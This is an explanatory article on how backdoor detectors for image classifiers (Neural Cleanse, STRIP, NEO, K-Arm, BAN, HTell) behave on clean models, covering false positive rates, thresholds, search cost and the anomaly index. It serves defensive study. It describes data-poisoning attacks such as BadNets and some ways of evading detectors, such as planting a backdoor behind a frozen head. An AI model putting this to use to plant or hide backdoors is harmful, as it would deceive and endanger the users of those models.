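# False positives in backdoor detection: how Neural Cleanse, STRIP and NEO behave on clean models

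## What backdoor detectors decide and what counts as a false alarm

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that somebody planted and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its user expects. Backdoor detectors look for models with backdoors or inputs with triggers. A detector makes a false alarm, or false positive, when it flags a model in which nobody planted a backdoor or an input that has no trigger.

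Research on backdoors in neural networks began in 2017, and most of it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and NEO are detectors for such classifiers, and all three date from 2019. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that too few report how a defence behaves when there is no attack.

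### How a backdoor gets into a model

The best-known attack works through the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and changed the copies' label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained an ordinary sign-recognition network on the original and altered images together. The network learned to recognise signs from the originals, but it also learned from the altered copies that a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed-limit sign. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants.

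On clean pictures, the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network the same team trained without a backdoor. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but accuracy on warning signs rose, so the average changed little. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of the stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the team photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A user who ordered or downloaded the network would have no clean network to compare it with, and an accuracy of 89.3% would not seem suspicious.

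Normal accuracy fell even less on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where one of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Across 90 versions of that attack, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The team had checked that this corner is dark in every unaltered image, so that no clean digit would set off the backdoor by accident. Ordinary validation, in which the user measures accuracy on pictures held back from training, misses the backdoor because those pictures are all clean and don't trigger it.

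In these two experiments, the trigger turned one class into another. Neural Cleanse and STRIP mainly target a broader kind of backdoor, in which the trigger overrides every class. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, define a backdoor as a hidden pattern, trained into the network, that sends arbitrary inputs to one target class. They distinguish it from an adversarial example, an alteration computed to fool an untampered model on one image, with no effect on other images. A backdoor trigger works on almost any image.

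### Three places to look

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sorts defences by whether they examine the training data, the finished model, or the inputs it receives in use.

Only someone with access to the training data can search it for stamped and relabelled pictures. Spectral Signatures, a 2018 method, does this statistically, using the tendency of poisoned data to split into a large group of correctly labelled examples and a small group of mislabelled ones. Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019), who introduced NEO in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, object that the user of a backdoored model is unlikely ever to have the poisoned data.

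Neural Cleanse examines a trained model before deployment. It takes the model and some correctly labelled images, and reports whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, the suspected target class. For each class, it computes the smallest pattern that makes the model classify images from all other classes as that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, Neural Cleanse treats that pattern as a planted trigger.

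STRIP and NEO run while the model is in use and examine pictures as they arrive. STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming picture with a series of other pictures and flags it if the model's prediction hardly varies, since a trigger tends to dominate the rest of the picture. NEO covers small regions of the picture. If covering a region changes the prediction, NEO pastes that region onto clean pictures and checks whether their predictions change too.

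| Detector | What it examines | When it runs | What a false alarm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | the model as a whole | before use | a clean model flagged as backdoored |
| STRIP | one input at a time | during use | a clean input flagged as triggered |
| NEO | one input at a time | during use | a clean input flagged as triggered |

None of these detectors runs during training. Defences that do make up 33% of those Abad and colleagues reviewed, but they require control over the training process. Nearly 60% work on a model after training. Abad and colleagues regret this emphasis because the attack has already succeeded by then, and they think defending at earlier stages is more effective.

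*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, explains that many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or nothing of how they were trained. These organisations can inspect only the model file and its inputs, which is the practical reason for checking finished models.

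### Four outcomes and two rates

A detector's verdict on a model or an input has four possible outcomes, and all four occurred in a test of NEO. Udeshi and colleagues used NEO to check 500 traffic-sign pictures, 50 of which contained the trigger, before they reached a backdoored classifier.

| | Picture with trigger | Clean picture |
|---|---|---|
| NEO raises an alarm | 38 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) |
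| NEO raises no alarm | 12 (false negatives) | 442 (true negatives) |

The detection rate is the share of triggered pictures that the detector flags:

detection rate = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 38 / 50 = 76%

The false positive rate is the share of clean pictures that it flags:

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 8 / 450 ≈ 1.8%

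Neither rate depends on how many of the 500 pictures carried a trigger, because each has its own denominator. In this test, 38 of the 46 alarms were correct, but that share would be much lower if triggers were rarer.

Papers use different names for these quantities. Gao and colleagues use terms from access control. Their false rejection rate is the false positive rate for inputs, and their false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that the detector accepts, or 100% minus the detection rate. Guo and colleagues use the true positive rate, which is the detection rate, and the true negative rate, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. They discuss both under the heading "Precision", which in statistics usually means the share of alarms that are correct.

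### Moving the threshold

Behind the yes or no there is normally a score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score in STRIP is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are on the blended pictures. Low entropy is suspicious. On MNIST digits with a small square as the trigger, Gao and colleagues tried three thresholds:

| Entropy threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
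|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 3% | 99.25% |
| 0.046 | 2% | 98.9% |
| 0.026 | 1% | 98.15% |

The last row has about 40 fewer false alarms than the first per 2,000 clean digits, but it misses 22 more triggered digits per 2,000. Which row is best depends on how harmful each kind of error is to the user. Gao and colleagues advise users with extreme security concerns to accept more false alarms.

NEO's threshold works in the opposite direction. It is the share of clean pictures whose label must change before NEO confirms an alarm, so a higher threshold means fewer alarms. Udeshi and colleagues warn that a low threshold may produce many false positives and a high one may fail to confirm real backdoors. In the test above, NEO had 40 correct alarms and 15 false ones before the confirmation step. With the threshold at 0.8, that step removed seven of the false alarms and two of the correct ones.

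The trade-off between false alarms and missed triggers depends on how far the scores of clean and triggered inputs overlap. In one of the STRIP tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the lowest score among 2,000 clean pictures was 0.029 and the highest among 2,000 triggered pictures was below 0.00000001. Any threshold between those values separates the two groups without error. Gao and colleagues set the threshold from clean inputs alone, because a user has no triggered examples to test with. The user can therefore choose the false positive rate in advance but cannot measure the detection rate, and would not notice if an attacker made the scores overlap.

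A false positive rate means little by itself. A detector can reach a 0% false positive rate by never raising an alarm, or a 100% detection rate by always raising one, and be useless either way. Comparing detectors therefore requires both rates at the same threshold, and it is easy to overlook one of them. Gao and colleagues write that a false rejection rate of 1% always kept the false acceptance rate below 1% in their case studies, but their own results show a false acceptance rate of 1.85% for the square trigger.

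A detection rate without a false positive rate is as uninformative as a false positive rate without a detection rate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *SecurityNet* that a detector is practical only if its false positive rate is also acceptably low. They ran Neural Cleanse, STRIP and NEO on public models that they presumed clean, so they could measure false positive rates but not detection rates.

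### Rates per model and rates per input

The false positive rate of Neural Cleanse is the share of clean models it wrongly flags, while those of STRIP and NEO are primarily shares of clean inputs, so the same percentage means different things. If a classifier handles 1,000 clean pictures a day, an input-level rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms a day for as long as the model stays in service. With a model-level rate of 1%, a user who checks 100 clean models before deployment wrongly suspects about one of them.

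A false alarm about an input may make the system refuse one picture, while a false alarm about a model may lead the user to discard the whole model. Wang and colleagues point out that a replacement can be hard to find, for instance when the user has an uncommon task or lacks the original training data.

A detector that checks inputs can also be used to judge the model. Gao and colleagues treat a triggered input as a sign that the model itself is very likely backdoored. If one alarm were enough to label a model backdoored, and each clean input had an independent chance *p* of causing a false alarm, the chance of mislabeling a clean model after *n* inputs would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1%, that is 63% after 100 inputs and over 99% after 500. Real inputs are not fully independent, so these figures are only a guide, but a low false-alarm rate per input does not guarantee a low rate per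 model.

The false alarm rate may also depend on whether the model receiving the clean inputs is backdoored. NEO's eight false alarms came from clean pictures given to a backdoored classifier, so they measure how much NEO would disturb normal use of such a model. NEO might flag inputs to a clean model at a different rate.

### What "clean" means for a downloaded model

An alarm about a model is false only if the model is clean, and for a downloaded model that is usually an assumption. Zhang and colleagues describe the models in their collection as "supposedly free of backdoors", largely because of where they came from. They trust models from the official library of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, more than those from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, whose quality they say they cannot guarantee in the same way. They also inspected by hand the patterns that Neural Cleanse produced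 for the models it flagged, and concluded that these were not real triggers. Such a check is useful against a crude trigger like a yellow square, but weaker against the invisible triggers that researchers have since designed, several of which Guo and colleagues describe.

Getting a model from a good source helps only if nobody has altered the file before it arrives. Repositories can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. When Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of trained models, they found 22 entries with no hash. One well-known model had a hash that did not match the download, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The cause was probably innocent. Gu and colleagues guessed that somebody had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*,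 Gu, Liu and colleagues also reported weaknesses in the Keras model library that would let an attacker swap a model during download. Digital signatures, which the original paper recommends, would make that harder, but a valid signature shows only who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, not that the publisher trained the model honestly or on honest data.

Training a model oneself gives better grounds for calling it clean, but not certainty, because an attacker can leave poisoned pictures on the internet for others to collect. Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained by security researchers for their own experiments are often less accurate than the models people download, so a false positive rate measured on the researchers' models may not hold for downloaded ones. According to Reese and colleagues, defenders who have tried to remove a backdoor cannot be certain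 that the model is completely clean either.

If a collection of supposedly clean models contains a backdoored one, correctly detecting it counts as a false positive, and the measured false positive rate is too high. A model can also have a natural backdoor, a small pattern that controls its output and that it learned in ordinary training without anyone planting it. An alarm about such a model is a false positive under the definition used here, even though the pattern works.

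## How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger, and what the search costs

The user of Neural Cleanse knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so the method treats each class in turn as a possible target and searches for a small pattern that could be its trigger. This search takes nearly all the computing time, and false alarms come from the patterns it finds in clean models.

### The search for one class

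Wang and colleagues describe a possible trigger with two arrays of numbers. The pattern Δ is a complete picture, with a colour for every pixel. The mask *m* has one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern shows there. Stamping the trigger on an image *x* gives a new image *x*′:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

At each pixel, the mask value *m* sets how much the pattern replaces the image's own colour, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1, with values in between mixing the two. A Post-it note on a stop sign would have *m* = 1 inside the note and *m* = 0 everywhere else. Attackers at the time used only such all-or-nothing masks, but the search needs the intermediate values because it works by making many small changes.

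For a given class *t*, the search adjusts *m* and Δ to make the following sum as small as possible over a set of clean images:

loss(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ · |*m*|

Here *f* is the model, and the loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives class *t* a high probability. The term |*m*| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers, so a solid 4 × 4 square has a mask size of 16. The weight λ balances the two aims. With a small λ, the search finds patterns that work on nearly every image but may cover much of it. Raising λ makes the patterns more compact, but they may then fail on many images. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class *t*.

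Each step of the search has the same four parts:

1. Stamp the current trigger on a batch of clean images.
2. Run the model forward to get its predictions.
3. Run the calculation backward to find how a small change in each value of *m* and Δ would alter the sum.
4. Change *m* and Δ slightly in the direction that lowers the sum.

Neural Cleanse keeps the model's weights fixed and repeats these steps until the trigger stops improving, then starts again with the next class. It produces one candidate trigger and one mask size per class, so a model with ten classes yields ten candidates.

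### Why every class yields a candidate

Neural Cleanse assumes that a planted trigger is a shortcut to the attacker's target class. To make a clean model classify pictures of every other traffic sign as "speed limit", a pattern has to outweigh everything else in those pictures, while the trigger alone is enough in a model with a backdoor for that class. The smallest mask for the target class therefore can't be larger than the trigger, which attackers keep small to avoid notice. Wang and colleagues expect all the other classes to need much larger masks.

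The upper limit on the size of the target class's mask follows from what a trigger does, provided the search finds the best solution. The expectation that other classes need larger masks is only an assumption about how models usually behave. A clean class that needs only a small mask violates this assumption and can cause a false alarm.

A clean model also yields a full set of candidates, because the search always has a solution. If *m* is 1 everywhere and Δ is a picture of a speed-limit sign, every stamped image becomes that picture, and the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign. The search can improve on this solution only by shrinking the mask. Each candidate from a clean model changes the class of nearly all images, just as a planted trigger would. The two differ in size, which Neural Cleanse converts into a score for each class, called the anomaly index.

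A candidate also doesn't have to look like the attacker's trigger, because the search looks for the most compact pattern that works, whether or not anybody planted it. In a backdoored model for recognising the faces of 65 public figures, the planted square had a mask size of 576 and the candidate 171. In another face model, whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the planted trigger had a mask size of 3,481 and the candidate 311, and the candidate appeared in a different part of the picture. Both candidates still set off the backdoor.

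### How the cost grows

Because the search repeats the same work for every class, its running time is a product:

time ≈ number of classes × steps per class × time for one forward and backward pass

Wang and colleagues measured an average search time of 14.6 seconds per class on a model that recognises 1,283 faces from YouTube videos, or 5.2 hours for all the classes on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. For more complicated models, such as one with 2,622 faces, they estimated that the full search could take up to 17 days. That model has only about twice as many classes, but 17 days is over nine minutes per class. Each pass takes longer because the images have 19 times as many pixels and the network has twice as many layers. Splitting the classes among several graphics cards shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

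These figures assume a trigger that works on images of every class. Some triggers, like the yellow square that made a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, work on only one source class. To find those, the search must try each pair of source and target classes, and *N* classes make *N* × (*N* − 1) pairs. A model with 23 classes has 506 pairs, and one with 1,000 classes has 999,000. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class model within 15 hours.

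Reese and colleagues, who wrote the final report on the US research programme TrojAI, found that trigger search in general achieved acceptable results in more than half of the programme's test rounds. But they describe it as demanding in computation and tuning, and less feasible for large-scale or real-time use.

### Stopping early

Wang and colleagues proposed a faster version after noticing that the search finds an approximate trigger in its first few steps and spends the rest of the time refining it. On the YouTube model, they ranked all 1,283 classes by mask size after each iteration and tracked the 100 with the smallest masks. After about ten iterations, about 80 of those 100 stayed the same from one iteration to the next. They stopped the search after 35 minutes, once this overlap had remained above 50 for ten iterations.

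They then spent another 44 minutes running the full search on those 100 suspicious classes and on 100 others chosen at random, to learn what mask sizes were normal for this model. The whole procedure took 1.3 hours, a quarter of the original time, and found the right target class with almost the same anomaly index, 3.92 instead of 3.91.

The shorter search also wrongly tagged fewer clean classes as targets: 9, compared with 23 for the full search. The model did have a backdoor, so these errors aren't model-level false positives, but in a clean model a single wrongly tagged class is enough for a false alarm. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a class dropped after the first stage can no longer be tagged, even if a longer search would have found a small mask for it.

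In that test, the saving did not reduce accuracy. Shen and colleagues had much worse results when they tried early selection on models from the TrojAI competition, whose organisers supplied large collections of clean and backdoored models. In one model with 14 classes, they kept the five classes with the smallest patterns after ten steps. The target class's pattern was still larger than most, so they dropped that class and missed the backdoor. Over four rounds of the competition, early selection classified 58% of models correctly, not much better than random guessing.

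### K-Arm: dividing the effort among classes

Shen and colleagues instead propose K-Arm, which never permanently rules out a class because of a slow start. The name comes from the problem of a gambler facing *k* slot machines, who must choose which arm to pull next while still learning which one pays best. Here, each class is an arm, and so is each pair of classes if the backdoor might affect only one source class.

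K-Arm begins with two rounds on every arm. In each round it tries to find a smaller pattern that still works on at least 99% of the images. It then works on one arm at a time. In 70% of rounds it picks the arm with the best score, which is higher for patterns that are small or have been shrinking quickly. In the other 30% it picks an arm at random, so that classes with low scores still get some rounds. When a pattern is small enough or time runs out, K-Arm compares the size of the smallest mask with a fixed limit. In a sample of backdoored TrojAI models, the target class had the smallest pattern in 60–70% of cases after the opening rounds and in about 90% by the end.

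K-Arm makes two additions that affect speed and false alarms, and the first is a quick check before the search. Poisoned training tends to raise the target class's score even on clean images, because the relabelled pictures still contain their ordinary content. So when K-Arm looks for a trigger that works on all classes, it searches only the classes that the model ranks in its top quarter for at least 65% of clean images. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, this left about 20 to search.

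K-Arm's other addition is a symmetry test. In one clean TrojAI model, a small pattern turned images of class 4 into class 20 because it resembled the symbol in the middle of the class 20 sign. Neural Cleanse flagged the model as backdoored. When two classes look alike, a small pattern usually works in both directions, whereas a planted backdoor usually works in only one. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and prioritizes pairs where the reverse change is much harder.

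Shen and colleagues give these averages for the second to fourth rounds of the competition:

| Method | Models classified correctly | Time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | 32,000 s |
| K-Arm | 79% | 1,773 s |
| K-Arm with the quick check | 78% | 138 s |
| K-Arm with the quick check and symmetry test | 89% | 278 s |

The quick check made K-Arm almost 13 times faster and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. Adding the symmetry test doubled the running time but raised accuracy by 11 points. These are overall accuracies, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 11% error rate came from false alarms. In a smaller test on seven clean ImageNet models and seven with a trigger for all classes, K-Arm with the quick check classified all 14 correctly, so it had no false alarms. It took an average of 224 seconds per model. Neural Cleanse took 221,000 seconds per model, about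 61 hours, and was right in 71% of cases.

Shen and colleagues think that Neural Cleanse is less accurate partly because it searches so thoroughly. It optimises hard for every clean class, and so finds many small natural patterns that behave like triggers. This would also fit the results for the YouTube model, where the full search wrongly tagged 23 classes and the short one 9, though that was a single model. A longer search shrinks the masks of clean classes as well as the target class, so it does not necessarily make the verdict more reliable.

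### Searching without a loop over classes

K-Arm still has to spend at least a little time on every class that passes the quick check. Later methods remove the loop over classes. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse takes 74.84 seconds per sample on traffic signs and 249.69 seconds on faces, while its own screening step, which has no such loop, takes 0.27 and 0.53 seconds. A slower second step takes 541 seconds on faces, but it runs only on samples that the screening has flagged.

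*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes BTI-DBF, a method that searches for a trigger without guessing the target class. A classifier converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layers turn these into a class. BTI-DBF first selects the features that the model needs to classify clean images correctly, such that the remaining features alone lead to wrong answers. It then trains a second network to make limited changes to images that alter the remaining features as much as possible while leaving the selected ones alone. If the model has a backdoor, the altered images should activate it, and the model should assign most of them to the target class.

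On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds, less than a third of the time taken by the fastest earlier method in the comparison. It identified the correct target class in at least 98% of trials for each of six attacks. Neural Cleanse was correct in 100% of trials for three of the attacks but only 16–18% for the other three. All the models in this test had backdoors, so it could not measure false positives.

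*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that BTI-DBF can select too many features in its first step because nothing discourages large selections. In one model with a simple square trigger, the selection grew to cover nearly all of the 8,192 features, leaving almost none in which to look for a backdoor. BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 models with this kind of trigger, but flagged 18 after the team added a penalty for large selections. With the penalty, false alarms also fell from three to none on ten clean models trained on a 200-class part of ImageNet.

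Their own detector, BAN, keeps the penalised selection but changes the weights of the model's neurons instead of training a network to produce triggers. It changes the weights by small percentages, chosen to cause as many errors on clean images as possible. These errors spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model the changes tend to activate the shortcut, so the errors collect in the target class. To strengthen the effect, BAN classifies the images using mainly the features outside the selection, then checks whether one class receives an unusual share of them.

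BAN took 55.95 seconds on CIFAR-10 and BTI-DBF took 76.90, so BAN was 1.37 times faster. On the 200-class ImageNet models, BAN took 1,132.85 seconds and BTI-DBF took 5,792.51, so BAN was 5.11 times faster. The team estimated that FeatureRE, a 2022 method that searches class by class, would need more than 400 hours for one of these models.

The following counts combine the team's results for three network designs on CIFAR-10. The simple triggers are a small square and a faint pattern blended over the whole image. The complex ones warp the image, slightly reduce its range of colours, or differ from image to image.

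| Detector | Models with simple triggers flagged | Models with complex triggers flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 115 of 120 | 43 of 180 | 0 of 60 |
| BTI-DBF, repaired | 108 of 120 | 152 of 180 | 9 of 60 |
| BAN | 114 of 120 | 176 of 180 | 0 of 60 |

BAN was both fast and accurate in this test. It missed few backdoors of either kind and raised no false alarms, although zero in 60 is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 5%. Repaired BTI-DBF found far more of the complex triggers than Neural Cleanse did, but its false positive rate was 15%. Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms and did well on the kind of trigger it was designed for, but it was weak at detecting the complex ones.

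### Head Random Probing: no search at all

The fastest of these methods, HTell (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*), doesn't search for a trigger. It examines only a model's head, the last part, which turns features into a class. HTell feeds the head random numbers in place of features from real images. A clean head should assign these inputs fairly evenly across the classes. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so more of the random inputs fall into it. For most network designs, HTell averages each class's probability over the random inputs and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

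HTell needs no images from the user, no backward passes and no repetition for each class. In the main test, it took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model. It detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and flagged nine of 426 clean ones (2.11%).

Neural Cleanse was too slow to run on the full collection, so Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on a smaller set with 232 clean models. They also shortened Neural Cleanse's search on the two datasets with the most classes, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TinyImageNet. In the table, DR is the detection rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

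| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: time | DR | FPR | HTell: time | DR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 231 s | 100% | 0% | 1.26 ms | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 377 s | 52.8% | 18.2% | 8.46 ms | 98.1% | 3.9% |
| GTSRB | 4,230 s | 54.2% | 12.8% | 12.98 ms | 99.1% | 1.1% |
| TinyImageNet | over 24 h | 61.1% | 15.9% | 15.29 ms | 99.3% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues report an overall false positive rate of 15.09% for Neural Cleanse, against 1.72% for HTell on the same models. Their overall detection rate for Neural Cleanse, 47.19%, must be a mistake, because it is lower than the rate on each of the four datasets. Weighting those four rates by the number of models gives about 56%.

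The 18.2% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 contrasts with the result of Xu, Liu and colleagues, who found no false alarms in 60 models on the same dataset. The two teams trained different clean models and used different settings. For instance, Yu and colleagues tuned the Neural Cleanse threshold separately for each dataset and network design. The method therefore has no fixed false positive rate.

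DQ, an older method that inspects only the weights of the last layer, took just 0.22 milliseconds in the same comparison, but it found only 57.8% of the backdoored models and flagged 15.5% of the clean ones. HTell is more accurate, at least against attackers who don't know about it, but it needs a lot of preparation. To set it up, Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models and chose the threshold for each network design that caught the most backdoors while keeping false positives below 5%. A user with a new kind of network would have to repeat this, whereas Neural Cleanse needs only the suspect model and some clean images.

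If attackers first train a clean model, then freeze its head and plant the backdoor in the earlier layers, HTell's detection rate falls to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB. Feeding in the random numbers one stage earlier restores the detection rate to around 90%. Detecting backdoors planted without changing any labels in the training data requires a modified version of HTell, which wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean models.

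When HTell raises an alarm, it reports only a class and a score. Neural Cleanse also produces a candidate trigger, which a person can look at and test on other images. Zhang and colleagues did this when they judged Neural Cleanse's alarms on public models to be false. Without a candidate trigger to examine, a false alarm from HTell is harder to recognise.

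## How Neural Cleanse turns trigger sizes into a verdict

The trigger search produces one mask size per class, and the verdict depends on whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse compares each class's mask size with those of the other classes in the same model, because no fixed limit in pixels would work for every model. In the backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested, the target class's candidate trigger had a mask size of 12 for handwritten digits and 574 in one of the face models.

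### The anomaly index

Neural Cleanse first takes the median of all the mask sizes, which is the middle value when they are in order, and measures how far each size lies from it. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely the sizes spread. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation. Half of all values in a normal distribution (a bell curve) lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the middle, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1 / 0.6745 is 1.4826. If the mask sizes are normally distributed, a class with an index of 2 is about two standard deviations from the middle.

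Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large masks because a backdoor makes a class easier to reach, which shrinks its mask. It classifies the model as backdoored if it flags at least one class.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model has ten classes with the following mask sizes. The numbers are invented.

| Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
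|---|---|---|
| 42 | 30.5 | 2.74 |
| 60 | 12.5 | 1.12 |
| 64 | 8.5 | 0.76 |
| 68 | 4.5 | 0.40 |
| 71 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 74 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 76 | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| 79 | 6.5 | 0.58 |
| 83 | 10.5 | 0.94 |
| 88 | 15.5 | 1.39 |

The median is 72.5, halfway between 71 and 74. The median of the ten distances from it is 7.5, and 1.4826 × 7.5 is 11.12. The smallest mask is 30.5 below the median, so its index is 30.5 / 11.12 = 2.74, and Neural Cleanse flags the model.

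If the smallest mask were 51 instead of 42, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would be 21.5 / 11.12 = 1.93 and the model would pass. The verdict changes at a mask size of 50.3, although nothing about the model differs abruptly there, and a pattern of size 51 is almost as useful to an attacker as one of size 50.

The verdict also depends on the mask sizes of the other nine classes. If the smallest mask stays at 51 but the others are 66, 68, 70, 71, 74, 75, 77, 79 and 81, the median is still 72.5, but the MAD falls to 4.5. The index of the smallest class then rises to 3.22, so Neural Cleanse flags the model, although its easiest class is as hard to reach as before.

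The median and the MAD suit this task because one extreme value hardly affects them. If the smallest mask in the table had a size of 5, its anomaly index would be 6.07. A score based on the mean and standard deviation would be 2.65, because the extreme value would inflate the standard deviation.

This advantage disappears when many classes have backdoors. Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for several classes of a traffic-sign model. Once more than 8 of the 43 classes had one, the anomaly index no longer reliably identified them, even though the search still found a smaller mask for every backdoored class than for any clean class. Large triggers caused the same problem. When the planted square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels on a 32 × 32 image, the mask of the target class was no longer unusual and its index dropped below 2.

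### One threshold for many classes

According to Wang and colleagues, a value with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, and a model with an index above 3 is more than 99.7% likely to be infected. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) states the first claim more strongly, saying that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored.

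The percentages come from the bell curve, where about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the middle and 99.7% within three. They describe how rarely an ordinary value falls that far from the middle, not the probability that a model has a backdoor. In a collection of clean models, every alarm is false, however high the index.

They also refer to a single value, whereas Neural Cleanse checks every class and raises an alarm if any of them crosses the line. An idealised calculation, which is not a measurement from any of the papers, gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that the mask sizes of a clean model are independent of each other and follow a bell curve whose middle and spread are known exactly. Each class then has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the middle. The chance that at least one of *N* classes does so is

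1 − (1 − 0.023)^*N*

| Number of classes | Example | Chance of a false alarm at threshold 2 | Threshold for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | GTSRB | 63% | 3.04 |
| 65 | faces of public figures | 78% | 3.16 |
| 1,283 | YouTube faces | almost 100% | 3.94 |

This is the multiple-comparison problem, in which a result that is rare in one test becomes likely across many tests. *UMD* (2023), which introduces a detector for backdoors with several target classes, makes the same objection to a constant threshold and proposes one that rises with the number of sizes. The last column of the table applies its formula to the number of classes.

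At a threshold of 3.94, however, Neural Cleanse would narrowly miss the backdoored YouTube model, with its anomaly index of 3.91.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, include the number of comparisons in the score. They search for a pattern for every pair of source and target classes, which gives 90 sizes for a ten-class model. They then calculate the probability that the most extreme of 90 clean values would be at least as extreme as the one they found, and raise an alarm if it is below 5%. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, similarly corrects for the number of classes, but uses a fixed threshold when there are too few classes to estimate what is normal. Other papers only change the threshold. For example, *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) applies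 thresholds of 7 and 3 to a similar score for different attacks.

### The original test

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean originals. They trained four of the backdoored models themselves, for handwritten digits, traffic signs, YouTube faces and public figures. The other two, for recognising 2,622 faces, came from the team that invented a different kind of attack. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. The results were equally clear when they repeated the search with half of the test images instead of the training images.

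The separation is perfect, but it rests on only five distinct clean models, because the two models from the other team share one clean original. A detector that flags none of five clean models could still have a false positive rate as high as about 45%, since at that rate it would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Repeating the search with other images doesn't add any models. The rates of 20.9% and 13.7% that Zhang and colleagues later measured on public models are compatible with the original result.

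For the clean model with 2,622 faces, Wang and colleagues also used their faster search, which may have hidden some false alarms.

Even so, the five models show that the idealised calculation is flawed. It gives the clean models for digits, traffic signs and public figures only about a 7% chance of all passing. It also predicts that about 29 of the 1,283 classes in the clean YouTube model should fall below the line, but none did.

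### Why the bell curve is a poor guide

One reason is that mask sizes are probably skewed. They can't be smaller than zero, but they can be very large if a class is hard to imitate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distribution is asymmetric, and cite later work showing that the MAD can also be used for such distributions. The MAD still measures the spread of the sizes, but the 2.3% figure no longer applies.

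For example, suppose the logarithms of the mask sizes follow a bell curve, and about two-thirds of the classes have masks between 0.74 and 1.35 times the median size. Each class then has a 0.13% chance of falling below the line. The chance of a false alarm drops from 21% to 1.3% with ten classes and from 63% to 6% with 43. With 1,283 classes it would still be about 82%, so this amount of skew alone would not fully explain the YouTube result.

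With more skew, Neural Cleanse cannot flag any model, clean or backdoored. If the MAD is more than about 34% of the median, the cutoff of two standard deviations below the median is negative, and no mask can be that small.

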